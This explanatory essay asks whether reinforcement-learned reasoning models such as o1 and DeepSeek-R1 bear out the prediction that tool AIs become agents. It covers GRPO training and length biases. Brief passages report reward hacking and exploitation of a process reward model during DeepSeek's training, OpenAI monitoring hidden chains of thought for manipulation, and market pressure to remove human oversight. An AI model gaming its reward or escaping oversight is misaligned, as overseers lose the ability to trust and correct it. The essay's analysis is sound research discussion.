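# Do reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning confirm the prediction that AI tools become agents?

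## The prediction that tools would become agents

A tool AI computes an answer and shows it to a person, who decides what to do. An agent AI chooses and carries out actions itself in pursuit of a goal or reward. The distinction comes from a debate in the early 2010s about the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of mental work. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that an AGI could remain a tool and would be far safer that way. Some years later, the independent writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that choose how to compute would outperform systems that do not, so competition would turn tools into agents.

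"Want" in that title is a figure of speech. The pressure to turn tools into agents comes from the people who build, buy and compete with such systems.

Since 2024 there has been evidence to test the prediction against. The leading language models now learn through reinforcement learning how long to reason, when to backtrack and when to check their work, and they sell well. How strongly this supports the prediction depends on exactly what Gwern predicted and on what people who disagreed would have expected instead.

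### Language models that reason

A language model is a neural network (a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) that predicts text. It reads and writes tokens, units about the size of a short word or part of one. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a page takes several hundred rounds. Training on an enormous body of human text adjusts the numbers until the model assigns high probabilities to the tokens people wrote. Engineers call the model at this stage a base model.

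Each round uses roughly the same amount of computation, so a model that has to answer at once uses no more on a hard sum than on an easy one. A chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, removes that limit because every extra token adds another round of computation and records work that later rounds can use. The computation a model uses to answer, as opposed to the computation used to train it, is called test-time compute. One way to use more of it is to write a longer chain. Another is majority voting, which samples many answers to the same question and returns the most common one.

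In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the choices that earned more, without being shown the right ones. A chess program learns this way when it plays itself and is told only who won, whereas copying grandmasters' moves is imitation, a form of supervised learning. The most relevant version here is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, an automatic check marks the result, and training makes the tokens of a successful attempt more probable. A reasoning model is a language model that has had a lot of this training.

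A reasoning model ends its chain of thought by producing a token, and it can start rechecking a doubtful step by producing another, such as "wait". Training that changes which tokens a model prefers can therefore change how long it works and what it works on. Agency over computation here means a system's own choice of how much to compute, on what, and in what order, while it works on a task. This is much narrower than agency in the outside world. For example, a model might check a proof four times on its own initiative but take no outside action except displaying the proof.

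### Karnofsky's tools and agents

Karnofsky was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a research charity. The institute expected AGI to maximise a utility function, which gives each outcome a single numerical score for how good it is, and hoped to find a function that would be safe to maximise. Karnofsky thought this was hopeless and that the institute had overlooked an easier approach.

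Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice, and the program has no goal that misleading anyone would serve. Karnofsky described both tools and agents as first calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences and the next-best actions, whereas an agent executes the action. Programmers who can separate the calculation from the step that follows can build either a tool or an agent. For example, Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, could speak its answer on television or list its candidate answers with a score beside each. Karnofsky argued that nearly all software allowed this choice, so a tool ought to be "our default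 picture of how AGI will work".

In the essay, the tool treats its data as fixed and recommends collecting more if it needs it. Its developers may gradually stop reviewing these recommendations as they prove sound, which already allows for some growth in autonomy. When others objected that people racing for power would build agents anyway, Karnofsky did not deny it, but answered that the world would then need security measures against reckless programmers. He was firmer about what was possible and prudent than about what a market would do.

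Gwern's page misdates Karnofsky's essay to May 2013. *Tool AI*, an index page on LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, dates it to 11 May 2012, and the essay itself includes an update from September 2012. The idea is a year older, since Karnofsky refers readers to a fuller account in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the edited notes of a phone conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute.

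Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied in June 2012 that a tool would be about as hard to specify and make safe as an agent. In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong granted that tools are good at finding a route between towns but thought an agent would be much more useful for plans that involve research and experiment. His *Tools want to become agents* (2014) has a title similar to Gwern's but makes a different argument. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources its owner controls, those resources include the AI itself. The AI may be the most effective of them, so the best plan may well be to put it in charge. On this account, the pull towards agency comes from the tool's own answers and would exist even if the tool had no competitors.

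### The economic argument

Gwern's reply has an economic half and a half about intelligence. The economic half starts from the person who approves each step. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, holds that speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to that part's share of the time. If human review takes a share h of the time, and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

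1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

However large s grows, that factor stays below 1/h. Gwern takes the case of a high-frequency trading program whose overseer accounts for half of the delay in every decision: the firm can never do better than double its speed. (Gwern also puts the gain from abolishing a step that takes 10 per cent of the time at no more than 10 per cent. The exact limit is 1/0.9, or about 11 per cent.)

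The same formula shows why the temptation to drop review grows as machines get faster. If a decision takes nine seconds of machine time and one second of review, dropping the review saves only a tenth of the time, so a cautious firm might keep it. If the machine becomes a hundred times faster, the decision takes 1.09 seconds, including one second of review, and a firm that drops the review works about twelve times as fast as one that keeps it.

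Human oversight can add errors as well as delay. People who oversee a good machine lose the skill to correct it, and eventually they introduce more errors than they remove. In "advanced chess", where human players consult programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, on Gwern's account, players were winning because their human opponents had blundered, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. The prediction also rests on the view that people want results more than advice. A driver wants to be at the destination and accepts directions as a substitute. An investor would rather have the profit than excellent advice about a price that will hold for a few microseconds.

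The economic argument is strong for fast, repeated decisions, where advice is a poor substitute for action. It is weaker where the user wants the answer itself, such as an explanation or a proof to read. Gwern also allows that laws, fear of rare disasters and unusual local circumstances may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, while the economic pressure to adopt them remains. That is sensible, but it makes the argument hard to refute, because such restraints could always explain why a market kept using tools.

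### The argument from intelligence

The other half is bolder, since it would hold even if human review took no time or money. Gwern argues that an agent will be better than a tool even at answering questions, which is the tool's own job. A system can learn more from some data points than from others, and some problems need more effort than others, so a system that can choose what to learn from and how hard to work on each problem wastes less effort.

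The clearest examples come from statistics. Researchers who check a medical trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need. An experiment that shifts its samples towards whatever is proving hard to measure can gain 50 per cent or more over one that divides them evenly. In machine learning, the best-known case is active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. For example, points along a line might be labelled "no" to the left of an unknown threshold and "yes" to the right. If the points are chosen at random, the number of labels needed to reduce the error to ε grows in proportion to 1/ε. A learner that always requests the label at the middle of the remaining uncertain stretch halves that stretch each time, so the number it needs is proportional to log(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand,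 random choice needs on the order of a thousand labels, and active learning on the order of ten.

These examples support only part of the argument. In each, a procedure that adapts to what it finds beats one that does not, but a statistician wrote the rule for adapting. Halving an interval, for example, is a fixed method that does not have to learn when to stop. The examples therefore leave open whether a machine should learn how to adapt for itself.

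Gwern's argument about learning by trial rests on the number of possible sequences of moves. With ten possible moves at each of ten steps, there are ten billion sequences, and if only one earns a reward, a program that moves at random will almost never find it. If it succeeds by luck, it is no more likely to succeed on the next try. An agent that learns from reward can repeat the successful sequence and try similar ones. Because success is so rare among random moves, a collection of random robot-arm movements would also contain hardly any successful grips to learn from. Gwern's main example is AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, which first learned to predict human players' moves and then rose from professional strength to well above any human by playing against itself.

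Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can do everything that a tool can, since it may always decline to act and merely report. Call the set of possible agents A and the set of possible tools T, so that A contains T, and let V stand for performance. Then

the largest V in A ≥ the largest V in T.

An agent does better than a tool where actions help, and does no worse elsewhere because it can behave as a tool. The proof requires that the agent have enough data to learn to stop acting where action is useless, and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration where action is useful. Gwern adds that a reader may accept all of this and still hold that agents and tools are equally intelligent.

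The inequality compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but training produces only what it can find with limited resources, and the larger set of agents takes longer to search. Gwern later concedes that agents are harder to implement, may need more or less data, and can require far more computation to train, though they eventually perform better. The proof therefore does not establish whether an agent or a tool would perform better with equal resources; experiments have to determine that.

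### Actions inside a computation

Gwern's essay about agents lists the places where a system can act, and this list links the essay to models that think before they answer. The outermost place is the world, where a program runs experiments or explores. The next ones in are the design of a network (its size, layout and settings), the choice of data to learn from, and the training process, where a program might choose its own learning rate or decide which examples to study next. The innermost actions take place within a single computation, and Gwern breaks these down further.

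A network can choose which parts of its input to work on, as a translation program does when it uses attention to return to the relevant words of the source sentence. It can choose which intermediate results to keep. It can consult an external memory store, database or search engine, or pass a problem to one of several specialised sub-networks. It can also choose how long to compute, which Gwern calls adaptive computation. The network repeats its work on the hard parts of a problem and moves quickly through the easy ones, and a penalty on each further step teaches it to finish. Finally, a system can treat its whole output as one action that earns a reward. A translation program is then trained to produce a good translation overall rather than to predict the most likely next word.

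A reasoning model that works longer on a hard problem closely fits the general principle in Gwern's entry on adaptive computation, but the mechanism is different. Gwern's examples, mostly networks for images, translation and games, adapt their computation through the network's architecture, while reasoning models do so through the text they write.

The list also uses the word "action" very broadly. An ordinary network learns attention by the same gradual adjustment as everything else, without trial and error or reward. If attention counts as a small amount of agency, then every modern language model had some before anyone trained it to reason, and so did Karnofsky's tools.

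Gwern has also revised the page for years, so its passages have different dates. Gwern's index, *'AI safety' tag*, dates the essay to 2016, but several passages are later. A remark on how well GPT-3 imitates agents must date from 2020 or later, since OpenAI released that model in 2020. A note on OpenAI's trouble getting good human ratings mentions GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The YouTube example, in which the site replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that learned by reinforcement, relies on a May 2019 talk. In that talk, the lead author called the new system the site's biggest single launch improvement in two years. The superset proof and the division into levels were in the early version, since Gwern referred readers to both in early online discussion of the essay.

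Even the 2016 core of the essay extended a trend that Gwern could already see. In *2016 News*, a review of that year, Gwern noted that researchers were increasingly using reinforcement learning to control memory and other components of networks. The results behind that trend informed the prediction, so they cannot also confirm it.

### Four claims in one prediction

Whether tools have become agents depends largely on how "agent" is defined. Gwern suggests that even Google Maps is a "secret agent", because Google tests changes on its users, their driving alters the traffic, and the company keeps whatever brings people back. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly treats a question-answering language model that interacts with a persistent world as an agent, though one with limited bandwidth, whose actions are pieces of text. In that sense, the prediction came true with the first public chatbot.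 By Karnofsky's definition, however, a system is not an agent, no matter how much it deliberates privately, as long as a person decides what to do with the result. It is more useful to divide the prediction into claims that can be tested against evidence.

The capability claim is that systems that choose their own computation get better results from the same resources. Gwern writes that inference and learning are more efficient when an algorithm "can choose how to compute on what data with which actions". Near the end of the essay, Gwern more specifically expects image-recognition networks with adaptive computation to be faster, at a given level of accuracy, than networks that run for a fixed number of steps. This prediction is the best one to test because it specifies that accuracy should be held constant.

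According to the learning claim, reinforcement learning is the best way to learn this control, better than rules written by hand. Gwern writes that it "is the least bad way to learn how to control something complex", though a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. Developers of reasoning models likewise train them on human text first and use reinforcement afterwards. However, nothing in Gwern's sentence shows when it was written, and its close match with later practice is a reason for caution about dating it to 2016.

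The market claim is that users and firms will prefer agents, so fixed systems will lose out: "autonomous agent AIs are what we and the free market want." Gwern calls the use of tools an unstable equilibrium because anyone who switches to agents gets both better actions and better answers.

The last claim, the expansion claim, is that systems with some agency will gain or be given more, including the ability to act in the outside world. Gwern argues less for this claim than for the others, offering only a parenthetical, "And agent AIs want more agency", and a broader remark that an algorithm can do more as it controls more of the layers between its core and its surroundings. The claim also does not follow from the others. Learning when to stop thinking does not teach a model to book a flight, for example. For control to spread outwards, each new layer has to bring further gains in capability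 and demand from buyers, while the risks also grow.

### What would count as confirmation

A success supports a theory over a rival only to the extent that it was less likely under the rival. By Bayes' theorem, an observation multiplies the odds of one theory against another by the observation's probability under the first theory divided by its probability under the second. Suppose, with invented figures, that the success of reasoning models was 90 per cent likely under Gwern's theory. If it was 10 per cent likely under a rival theory, the success multiplies the odds in favour of Gwern's theory by nine. If it was 80 per cent likely under the rival, the success multiplies those odds by 1.125, which barely changes them.

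Karnofsky's definition of a tool doesn't limit how long or how cleverly it may calculate. Google Maps searches through many routes before it displays one, and a chatbot that reasons for a minute before printing an answer also calculates first and displays second. The fact that such models answer well is therefore poor evidence for choosing between Karnofsky and Gwern. A more serious rival to Gwern's claim about capability is that extra computation helps no matter who directs it. An experiment can count against that view only if it gives both sides the same amount of computation. Gwern's claim would be false if a fixed procedure did as well as a model that allots its own effort, using the same number of tokens. The fixed procedure might be the same length of reasoning for every question, or a majority vote over a set number of samples.

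Engineers could write the controller themselves, as a programmed search with a stopping rule, or have the model imitate worked solutions. If such methods matched reinforcement learning with the same resources, the learning claim would fail. The base model may also already be able to do what the reasoning model does, only less reliably. Researchers examine this by comparing pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is right, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that is right one time in ten has about a 65 per cent chance of finding the answer in ten attempts. If the base model caught up with the reasoning model as k grew, that would suggest that training had taught the model to choose better among things it could already do. Whether that counts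 against Gwern is debatable, since choosing well is most of what "control" means.

The engineer Eric Drexler explicitly opposed the market claim. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), he expected narrow AI services to win, each mapping inputs to outputs in its own field. The claim would look false if buyers who were free to choose at full prices mostly stayed with models that do not reason, or if they paid for reasoning but insisted on setting its length themselves. Sales alone are weak evidence either way, because a reasoning model usually differs from its predecessor in several ways at once, and a customer who pays for better answers may not care what decides how long the model thinks.

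Expectations about the expansion claim have shifted as the technology has developed. When a LessWrong contributor asked in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023) who had forecast better, one commenter credited Karnofsky with foreseeing something like the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning in the end because people had begun to turn text generators into agents. By 2026, *From AGI to ASI* described the economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight as a significant driver towards autonomy. Anyone who already expected that pressure to prevail will learn little from the existence of AI agents alone. The order of events and their cause are more informative. The expansion claim would be doubtful if developers had kept their reasoning models to answering questions, or if the systems that now act in the world had come from a separate line of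 work and owed nothing to training in reasoning.

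## How reinforcement learning teaches a model to direct its own reasoning

Reinforcement learning works on decisions, so anyone who applies it to a language model first has to describe writing as a series of decisions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, set out the usual description. The state is the question q together with everything the model has written so far:

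s_t = (q, o_1, …, o_{t−1}).

Each action is choosing the next token, o_t. The policy, the rule that turns states into actions, is the model itself. It is written π_θ, where θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network. The next state is the old text with the new token added to the end. An attempt ends when the model produces an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. In the training described here, the model receives a reward only then.

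Stopping and rechecking are therefore actions like any other, so developers don't need to add a timer or a separate module for checking work. Training only has to make the tag that closes the reasoning less probable after a doubtful line and more probable after a successful check.

Training is difficult because it may have to improve thousands of token choices using a single mark at the end of each attempt. Gwern's example of ten billion sequences with one reward among them shows why a program that began with random tokens would fail to learn. A base model starts from a much better position because it has been trained on a great deal of mathematics and sometimes gets a problem right. Liu and colleagues point out that if none of a model's samples reaches a correct answer, there is no reward to learn from. They gave several base models 500 competition problems, with eight attempts at each,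 and all the models produced enough correct answers for training to begin.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

The first prominent model of this kind was OpenAI's o1, released in an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), attributes o1's abilities to a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that teaches the model to use its chain of thought productively. According to OpenAI, o1 learned to recognise and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try a different approach when the current one was failing, all of which are choices about what to compute next.

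OpenAI also published two charts of o1's accuracy on a mathematics contest. In one, accuracy rises with the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and in the other with the computation spent thinking about each problem. Both charts plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step along the axis multiplies it by the same factor. o1 scored much higher than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the improvement came from better control of its reasoning and how much from more computation.

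OpenAI withheld most of what an outsider would need to repeat the work, including the algorithm, the rewards, the training problems and the base model. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users and showed them a summary written by the model instead. The company cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the hidden text for problems such as signs that the model was manipulating the user. It argued that such monitoring works only if developers do not train the chain of thought to look compliant.

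OpenAI's description leaves open whether the model discovered its reasoning habits through trial and reward, or first imitated thousands of carefully written examples and then refined those habits. OpenAI also did not say whether the reward penalized length.

### The design of R1-Zero

Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a far more detailed account of its training method, along with the trained models. The preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes two of them. DeepSeek-R1 was for general use. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which is more informative for this question, was an experiment to see what reinforcement learning would do with very little human guidance.

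DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion adjustable numbers, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Developers normally fine-tune a base model on written examples of good answers before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that step. Its researchers suspected that human solutions would limit the model, partly because people often leave out the moments when they doubted and checked their work.

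DeepSeek put each problem in a short template that describes a conversation in which an assistant reasons about a question and then answers it, with separate tags around the reasoning and the answer. DeepSeek deliberately left out any instruction to reflect or to use a particular problem-solving method.

The reward came from two rules. The accuracy rule checked whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matched the known one, or whether a program passed a set of tests. The format rule checked that the reasoning was inside its tags. DeepSeek's collection of reasoning problems included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. It excluded mathematical proofs because a simple program could not mark them reliably, so R1-Zero learned to manage its reasoning only on problems with checkable answers.

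DeepSeek could have used another neural network to mark the answers, but feared reward hacking, in which a model finds answers that score well without being good. It later saw a case of this when it used such a network to reward helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell.

The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 graphics processors. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per processor-hour and excluding the much larger cost of the base model.

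### The GRPO objective

The algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and training compares them with one another. The objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_i { min( ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β D_i } ],

where

ρ_i = π_θ(o_i | q) / π_old(o_i | q),

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G),

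D_i = π_ref(o_i | q) / π_θ(o_i | q) − log[ π_ref(o_i | q) / π_θ(o_i | q) ] − 1.

Here q is a question from the training set, G is the number of answers in the group, o_i is the i-th answer (including its reasoning), and r_i is that answer's reward. The sum Σ_i runs over the group, and E is the average over many questions and groups. The policy π_old is the model as it was when it wrote the answers, and π_θ is the model during the update. The ratio ρ_i measures how much more or less probable the update has made answer i.

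The advantage, A_i, is the number of standard deviations (std) by which an answer's reward lies above or below the average for its group, which is the model's set of attempts at the same question. Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

The other terms limit how much each update changes the model. The function clip holds ρ_i between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number that the developers choose. If ε is 0.2, the first part of the objective stops growing once an update has made a good answer 20 per cent more probable, so raising its probability further brings no gain. D_i estimates how far the model has moved from a reference model, π_ref. It is zero when the two models give the answer the same probability and positive otherwise, and β sets its weight in the objective. In a run on a smaller model from the Qwen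 family, for which DeepSeek gives the settings, β was 0.001, each step used 32 questions with 16 answers per question, and the current model replaced the reference model every 400 steps.

GRPO's main advantage is that it needs fewer computing resources. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often as large as the first, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. That prediction is especially hard for a reasoning model, which may reverse itself later in the answer. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of a second network. In a test on mathematics problems, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO but came close after careful tuning, so GRPO's particular formula is probably not essential to the result.

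DeepSeek's choice of algorithm did affect the length of answers, however. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* explains that PPO usually subtracts a small penalty from the reward at every token for departing from the reference model. These penalties add up over a long answer and may discourage the model from writing one. GRPO applies the penalty in the loss function instead, which avoids this unintended pressure towards short answers.

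### One group of four answers

Suppose the model tries a problem four times. In every attempt it makes the same slip in algebra. In the first it then writes "wait", goes back over the line, corrects it and reaches the right answer. The other three attempts carry the slip through to the end. Leaving the format reward aside, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The advantages are therefore

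(1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73 for the first answer,

(0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58 for each of the others.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. At the start of an update, when ρ_i is 1, training adjusts θ to raise this sum for the first answer, with weight 1.73, and to lower it for the other three, with weight 0.58 each. The word "wait" and the tokens of the correction that followed it become more probable after a line like the faulty one. In the failed attempts, the tokens that continued without a correction become less probable.

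One group of attempts is weak evidence of which choices helped, since every token in a successful answer gets the same credit, including any that were useless. The useful choices can be identified only over many groups. Suppose a model rechecks its work in 10 per cent of attempts at some type of problem, and succeeds in 50 per cent of those attempts and 20 per cent of the others. The overall success rate is then 23 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.42. In a very large group, attempts with a recheck have an average advantage of +0.64 and the rest average −0.07, so training makes rechecking more common. If rechecking made no difference to success, both averages would be zero and training would not systematically increase it.

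The model learns when to stop through the same arithmetic. If attempts that end early fail more often, training makes the closing tag less probable at the points where they ended. But R1-Zero's reward includes no penalty for using more tokens. The networks with adaptive computation in Gwern's essay were penalised for each further step, so their training balanced accuracy against computation. R1-Zero's training favoured continuing whenever that might help and did little to discourage unnecessary reasoning.

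If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the average, so the group provides no training signal. Training therefore depends on problems that the model solves only some of the time.

### What happened during training

DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number. In the January preprint, R1-Zero's average score for a single attempt rises from 15.6 per cent to 71.0 per cent. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature* in September, gives the final figure as 77.9 per cent.

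The difference most likely comes from a change late in training. The revised preprint describes a jump in both score and answer length at about step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, and the higher figure may come from a model trained past that point. This is uncertain because R1-Zero's scores on several other tests, including a set of 500 mathematics problems and two programming tests, are identical in the January and September versions, as is its majority-voting score of 86.7 per cent on AIME. Either figure is a very large improvement over the base model.

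Accuracy improved most on hard problems. On MATH, a collection of competition questions graded from 1 to 5 by difficulty, accuracy at the easiest levels quickly reached 90 to 95 per cent and stayed there. At level 5 it rose from about 55 to about 90 per cent.

Meanwhile the answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek counted uses of ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

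The most famous example comes from an intermediate version of the model, which was solving an equation with one square root inside another. After several lines of algebra it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started again from the original equation. DeepSeek took this as a sign that the model had learned, without instruction, to give a problem more thought by re-evaluating its first approach.

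DeepSeek doubled the length limit at about the time "wait" became frequent, so Guo and colleagues go too far when they attribute the growth in thinking time to the model's own adaptation, with no outside modification. The model may also have used more reflective words, and done more checking, mainly because its answers got longer. When Liu and colleagues ran the base model and R1-Zero on 500 MATH problems, the average correct answer grew from 621 characters with the base model to 4,965 with R1-Zero, a factor of eight. If the answers in which DeepSeek counted reflective words grew by a similar factor, those words became no denser than before.

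### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, and it was poor at general writing and at following instructions. DeepSeek therefore built R1 from the same base model in four stages.

DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of long chains of thought, the "cold start" data. Many of these were correct answers from R1-Zero that people and another model had rewritten in a natural, first-person style. DeepSeek then trained the model with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, adding a reward for keeping to one language. Next, it sampled many answers from the resulting model, kept the correct and readable ones, and fine-tuned the base model on about 600,000 of them together with 200,000 examples of other tasks. A last round of reinforcement learning combined rule-based rewards for reasoning with scores from neural networks for helpfulness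 and harmlessness.

Guo and colleagues report results for each training stage, which show what each kind of training contributed. IF-Eval measures how well a model follows instructions, and Arena-Hard measures how its answers to open-ended requests compare with those of other models.

| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
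| R1 Dev1 | Imitation of cold-start examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| R1 Dev3 | Imitation of selected answers | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 79.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

The finished R1 scores only 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, so the extra stages mostly made the model more useful and pleasant. The step from Dev1 to Dev2 supports the learning claim, because reinforcement learning added 15 points to what a small set of examples had taught. The next step trained the model to imitate good reasoning that reinforcement learning had already produced, and it added about four more points.

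*DeepSeek-R1* compares two ways of training a smaller base model, Qwen2.5-32B. More than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning brought it to 47.0 per cent on AIME, while fine-tuning it on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, without reinforcement learning, brought it to 72.6 per cent. For a small model with a strong teacher available, imitation worked better and took less computation. A model can therefore have control over its reasoning without having learned it by trial and error. Reinforcement learning may still be the best way to discover such control, since the teacher acquired its own skill largely that way.

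R1 also reasons longer on harder problems. On a set of 2024 competition problems it averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning, with fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. For a sum such as 1 + 1 it tends to use fewer than 100. DeepSeek presents this as learned in training, but its engineers also influenced the lower end of the range. They prepared short worked solutions to trivial sums for the cold-start data, and for greetings such as "hello" they supplied answers with no chain of thought. They also caution that the vivid first-person style of R1's reasoning reflects their design choices and may lead users to trust it more than they should.

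### The methods DeepSeek dropped

Before settling on this recipe, DeepSeek tried two methods that give engineers more control over how the model reasons. One was a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution as well as the final answer. In principle, this solves the problem of having only one reward for thousands of tokens. But DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. Automatic scoring was unreliable, and people could not score enough steps by hand. The model being trained also learned to exploit the reward model, which then needed retraining. DeepSeek found process rewards useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but their benefit during reinforcement learning did not justify the extra computation.

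The other method was Monte Carlo tree search, which helped AlphaGo master Go. The program divides an answer into parts, explores several continuations of each part, and uses a value network to estimate which branches are promising. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each branch, but the search then sometimes got stuck on a mediocre solution. The value network was also difficult to train, and without a good one the model could not keep improving from its own searches.

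These failures favour Gwern's learning claim, since a simple reward for the outcome did better than more elaborate designs. The evidence is modest, though, because DeepSeek gives no scores for either attempt, both methods also involve learning, and the company warns that its difficulties do not prove that such methods cannot work.

Reinforcement from final answers failed in DeepSeek's early trials with two smaller models, which had 7 billion and 16 billion adjustable numbers. Their answers grew longer as training went on but became repetitive, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. DeepSeek saw substantial gains when it moved to models of 32 billion and above. In a separate test, a 7-billion model that specialised in mathematics did improve, so the knowledge in the base model seems to matter as well as its size.

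### Does longer reasoning show that the model learned to think?

Liu and colleagues suggest that part of the rise in R1-Zero's response length comes from how the training objective treats length. Many readers took the rise as a sign that the model was discovering the value of thought. The paper analyses a common form of GRPO that divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in it, |o_i|. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token receives a penalty of 0.0058 when the answer is 100 tokens long, but only 0.00058 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Wrong answers are therefore penalised less per token when they are longer, while among correct answers, training favours the short ones.

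The same paper reports a second distortion, caused by dividing by the standard deviation. If half of 16 answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, and dividing by it doubles each answer's difference from the average. If only one is correct, the standard deviation is about 0.24, and dividing by it multiplies the differences by about four. Very hard and very easy questions therefore get more weight than they otherwise would.

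To test the effect, Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". They used each method to train a Qwen model with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers on the same mathematics questions. Under both methods, answers at first grew longer as rewards rose. With ordinary GRPO, they kept growing after rewards began to rise more slowly, but with Dr. GRPO their length levelled off. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter, and its accuracy was about the same. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports the same bias in GRPO and links it to training on wrong answers. A related method that learned from both right and wrong answers produced longer text than one that learned only from right answers.

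So length by itself is poor evidence of better thinking. But the bias is unlikely to account for all of R1-Zero's growth. Answers also became longer in training with Dr. GRPO, and R1-Zero's correct answers grew eightfold even though the bias favours short correct answers. This second point is not decisive, because a habit of rambling in wrong answers might spread to right ones. It is unclear how much of the bias was present in R1-Zero's training, because the objective given above, from DeepSeek's paper, does not divide by length. The experiments with Dr. GRPO used much smaller models.

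A separate criticism is that the kind of self-checking seen in the "aha moment" was present before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero began, on 500 MATH questions and looked for signs of self-checking, using both a search for phrases such as "double-check" and judgments by another language model. The base model already produced a fair number of such passages, including ones with "aha" and "wait", as did nearly all the other base models they tried. Reinforcement learning made these passages more frequent.

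One reason may be the base model's training data. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages in that data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not add them on purpose. To rule out copied reasoning as the whole explanation, it repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before o1. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, against 7.9 per cent for the version Qwen's developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve reasoning in a model that was not trained on o1's output, although ordinary human writing also contains many examples of people reconsidering their answers.

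Rechecking doesn't always help, either. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 more answers to each, and compared the answers with and without reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. The comparison may understate the benefit of reflection, since a model is probably more likely to recheck an attempt that is already going badly. Still, it shows that apparent self-correction is not enough evidence that the model is using its effort well.

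Gwern's prediction depends more on whether training makes the model use "wait" at the right moments than on where the word first came from. R1-Zero's higher scores suggest that training improved its choices overall. Whether training also gave it abilities that the base model lacked is a separate dispute.

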